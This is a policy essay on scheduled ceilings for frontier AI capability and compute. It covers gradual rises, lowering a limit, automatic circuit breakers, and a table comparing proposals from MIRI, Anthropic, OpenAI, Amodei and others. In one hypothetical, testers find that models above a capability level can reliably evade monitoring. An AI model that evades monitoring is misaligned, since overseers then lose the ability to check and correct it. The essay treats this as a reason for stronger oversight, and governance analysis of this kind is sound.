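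The worry is more serious for a ceiling that might end suddenly. A law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a foreign breakthrough could frighten the government into repealing it. In month 36 the scheduled ceiling is 30 points below where the frontier would have been, and the cap is 40 points below. AI Impacts recommends deciding beforehand what comes after a ceiling, and suggests a gradually rising ceiling as an alternative to one that simply expires.

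felipecalerof observes that even a stable ceiling becomes harder to enforce as the gap widens, because more companies and countries can afford to break it. Davidson's "dry tinder" is a severe version of this problem. In the example, the gap grows by 10 points a year under the schedule and 15 under the cap, so the moving ceiling only slows the build-up. The gap would stop growing only if the ceiling rose faster or progress slowed by itself, perhaps because companies approached the physical limits of hardware.

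### Smaller steps and a gradual lift

A regulator could also raise the scheduled ceiling in monthly steps of 0.42 points. Each step would then equal about ten days of unrestrained progress instead of four months. The frontier would meet the ceiling in month 6, at 107.5 points, and then follow it without long waits or large jumps, except those caused by training one big model at a time.

This schedule is more permissive than the one with yearly steps because the limit starts rising immediately. The average limit over the three years is about 2.5 points higher. A regulator who wants the same average has to start at about 102.5, and companies would notice the lower starting point in the negotiations.

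Measurement limits how small the steps can usefully be. If the index is accurate only to within 2 points, inspectors can't distinguish a model that is legal today from one that won't be legal for almost five months. Small steps therefore work better for training compute, which inspectors can measure more precisely.

Reviewers can't produce a serious safety assessment every month, but they could approve a whole range at once and let the limit climb through it slowly. In the example, they accept the first package in month 8. The limit then climbs from 105 to 110 over the next year, stops there in month 20, and starts climbing again when they accept the second package in month 30. By month 36 it has reached 112.5. If a dangerous ability appears at 107 points, testers have a chance to find it while the best models are near 107, rather than after every company has jumped to 110. The disadvantage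 is that people wait up to a year for models that reviewers have already judged safe.

### Lowering the limit

The reviewers may also discover that they have already let the limit rise too far. LawAI thinks that any threshold will inevitably become obsolete and that lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update. For a ceiling, this has to include making it quick and easy to lower.

Suppose testers find in month 18 that models above 107 points can reliably evade monitoring, and the regulator lowers the scheduled ceiling from 110 to 107. The timetable has the ceiling rising to 115 in month 24. If the regulator leaves the timetable alone, the ceiling jumps by 8 points six months after the cut. If it moves the whole timetable down by 3 points, the ceiling rises to 112 instead. If it suspends the timetable, the ceiling stays at 107 until somebody shows that the monitoring works again.

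Suspension seems right when the regulator has found a danger, because the schedule assumed that safety research would keep up and it hasn't. Moving the timetable down makes more sense when the regulator has lowered a compute limit because algorithms improved. That cut corrects compute as a measure of capability and isn't evidence about whether the next level of capability is safe.

Models at 110 points already exist in month 18. If the cut applies only to new models, companies that expect it will hurry to finish theirs first. If companies must also withdraw existing models, a company that discovers a danger in its own model has a lot to lose by reporting it. Requiring withdrawal protects people better, but it needs outside testers with enough access to find dangers that companies would prefer not to report.

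felipecalerof suggests automatic circuit breakers, because central decision-making may be too slow for the pace of AI. They would tighten the limit as soon as some measurement crossed a threshold set in advance. Alternatively, the government could publish a path on which restrictions tighten or loosen by default unless somebody overrides it. An automatic cut needs a reliable signal, though, and Ho and colleagues' test for faster progress raised too many false alarms to provide one. A sensible compromise would let the limit fall automatically for a month or two and require a decision to keep it down.

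Some people will object to giving a government this power at all. felipecalerof mentions the worry that officials who have it will use it even when another tool would work better, but also sees a case for introducing a weak limit early, when doing so is politically easy, and tightening it if the evidence justifies it. Starting with a weak limit also lets officials practise while it restrains hardly anyone.

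### The proposals side by side

The actual proposals differ most in who judges the evidence. A qualified agency would judge it for Amodei's safety thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power but does not say where they should be set.

In the column for the default rule, "stays" means that the limit doesn't rise.

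| Proposal | Measured quantity | Trigger for a rise or permission | Judge | Default rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | Training compute, adjusted for algorithms | Calendar | None | Rises | None |
| Frontier and Horizon thresholds | Weighted compute, including earlier models | Calendar, every day | Expert board that can lower the limits | Rises | Inspectors who can halt runs |
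| *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* | Size of training runs | 1 January and at least one approved model of the previous size | National regulator | Stays | Access to the American market, export controls |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training compute | Agreement to change the threshold | United States and China, each with a veto | Stays | Chip monitoring, sanctions, force as a last resort |
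| Aguirre's gate closure | Training compute and running speed | Roughly provable safety | International agency | Stays | Registration and chip controls |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Capability | Agreed schedule and safety cases | American and Chinese governments | Governments bargain | Audits, mutual threat to destroy data centres |
| Anthropic's original policy | Dangerous abilities, tested as effective compute grows | Safeguards for the next safety level | Anthropic | Scaling continues unless tests find danger | Voluntary |
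| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous abilities | Sufficient safeguards | OpenAI | Development halts at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's common limits | Perplexity and other evaluations | Milestone in monitoring | None named | Stays | None |
| Amodei's waiting period | Capability gain over earlier models | 60 to 90 days | Agency that can extend the wait | Wait ends | Law, embedded evaluators |
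| Amodei's safety thresholds | Capability | Matching improvement in safety | Qualified agency | Model stays blocked | Law, embedded evaluators |
| AI Futures Project's age limit | Age of the model | Nine months | None | Wait ends | Auditors |
| AI Futures Project's risk limit | Estimated monthly risk | Estimate below the threshold | Independent assessors | Company waits | US government |
| felipecalerof's research cap | Yearly research compute | Approved safety case | Central body | Stays | Company compute records, limit on single runs |
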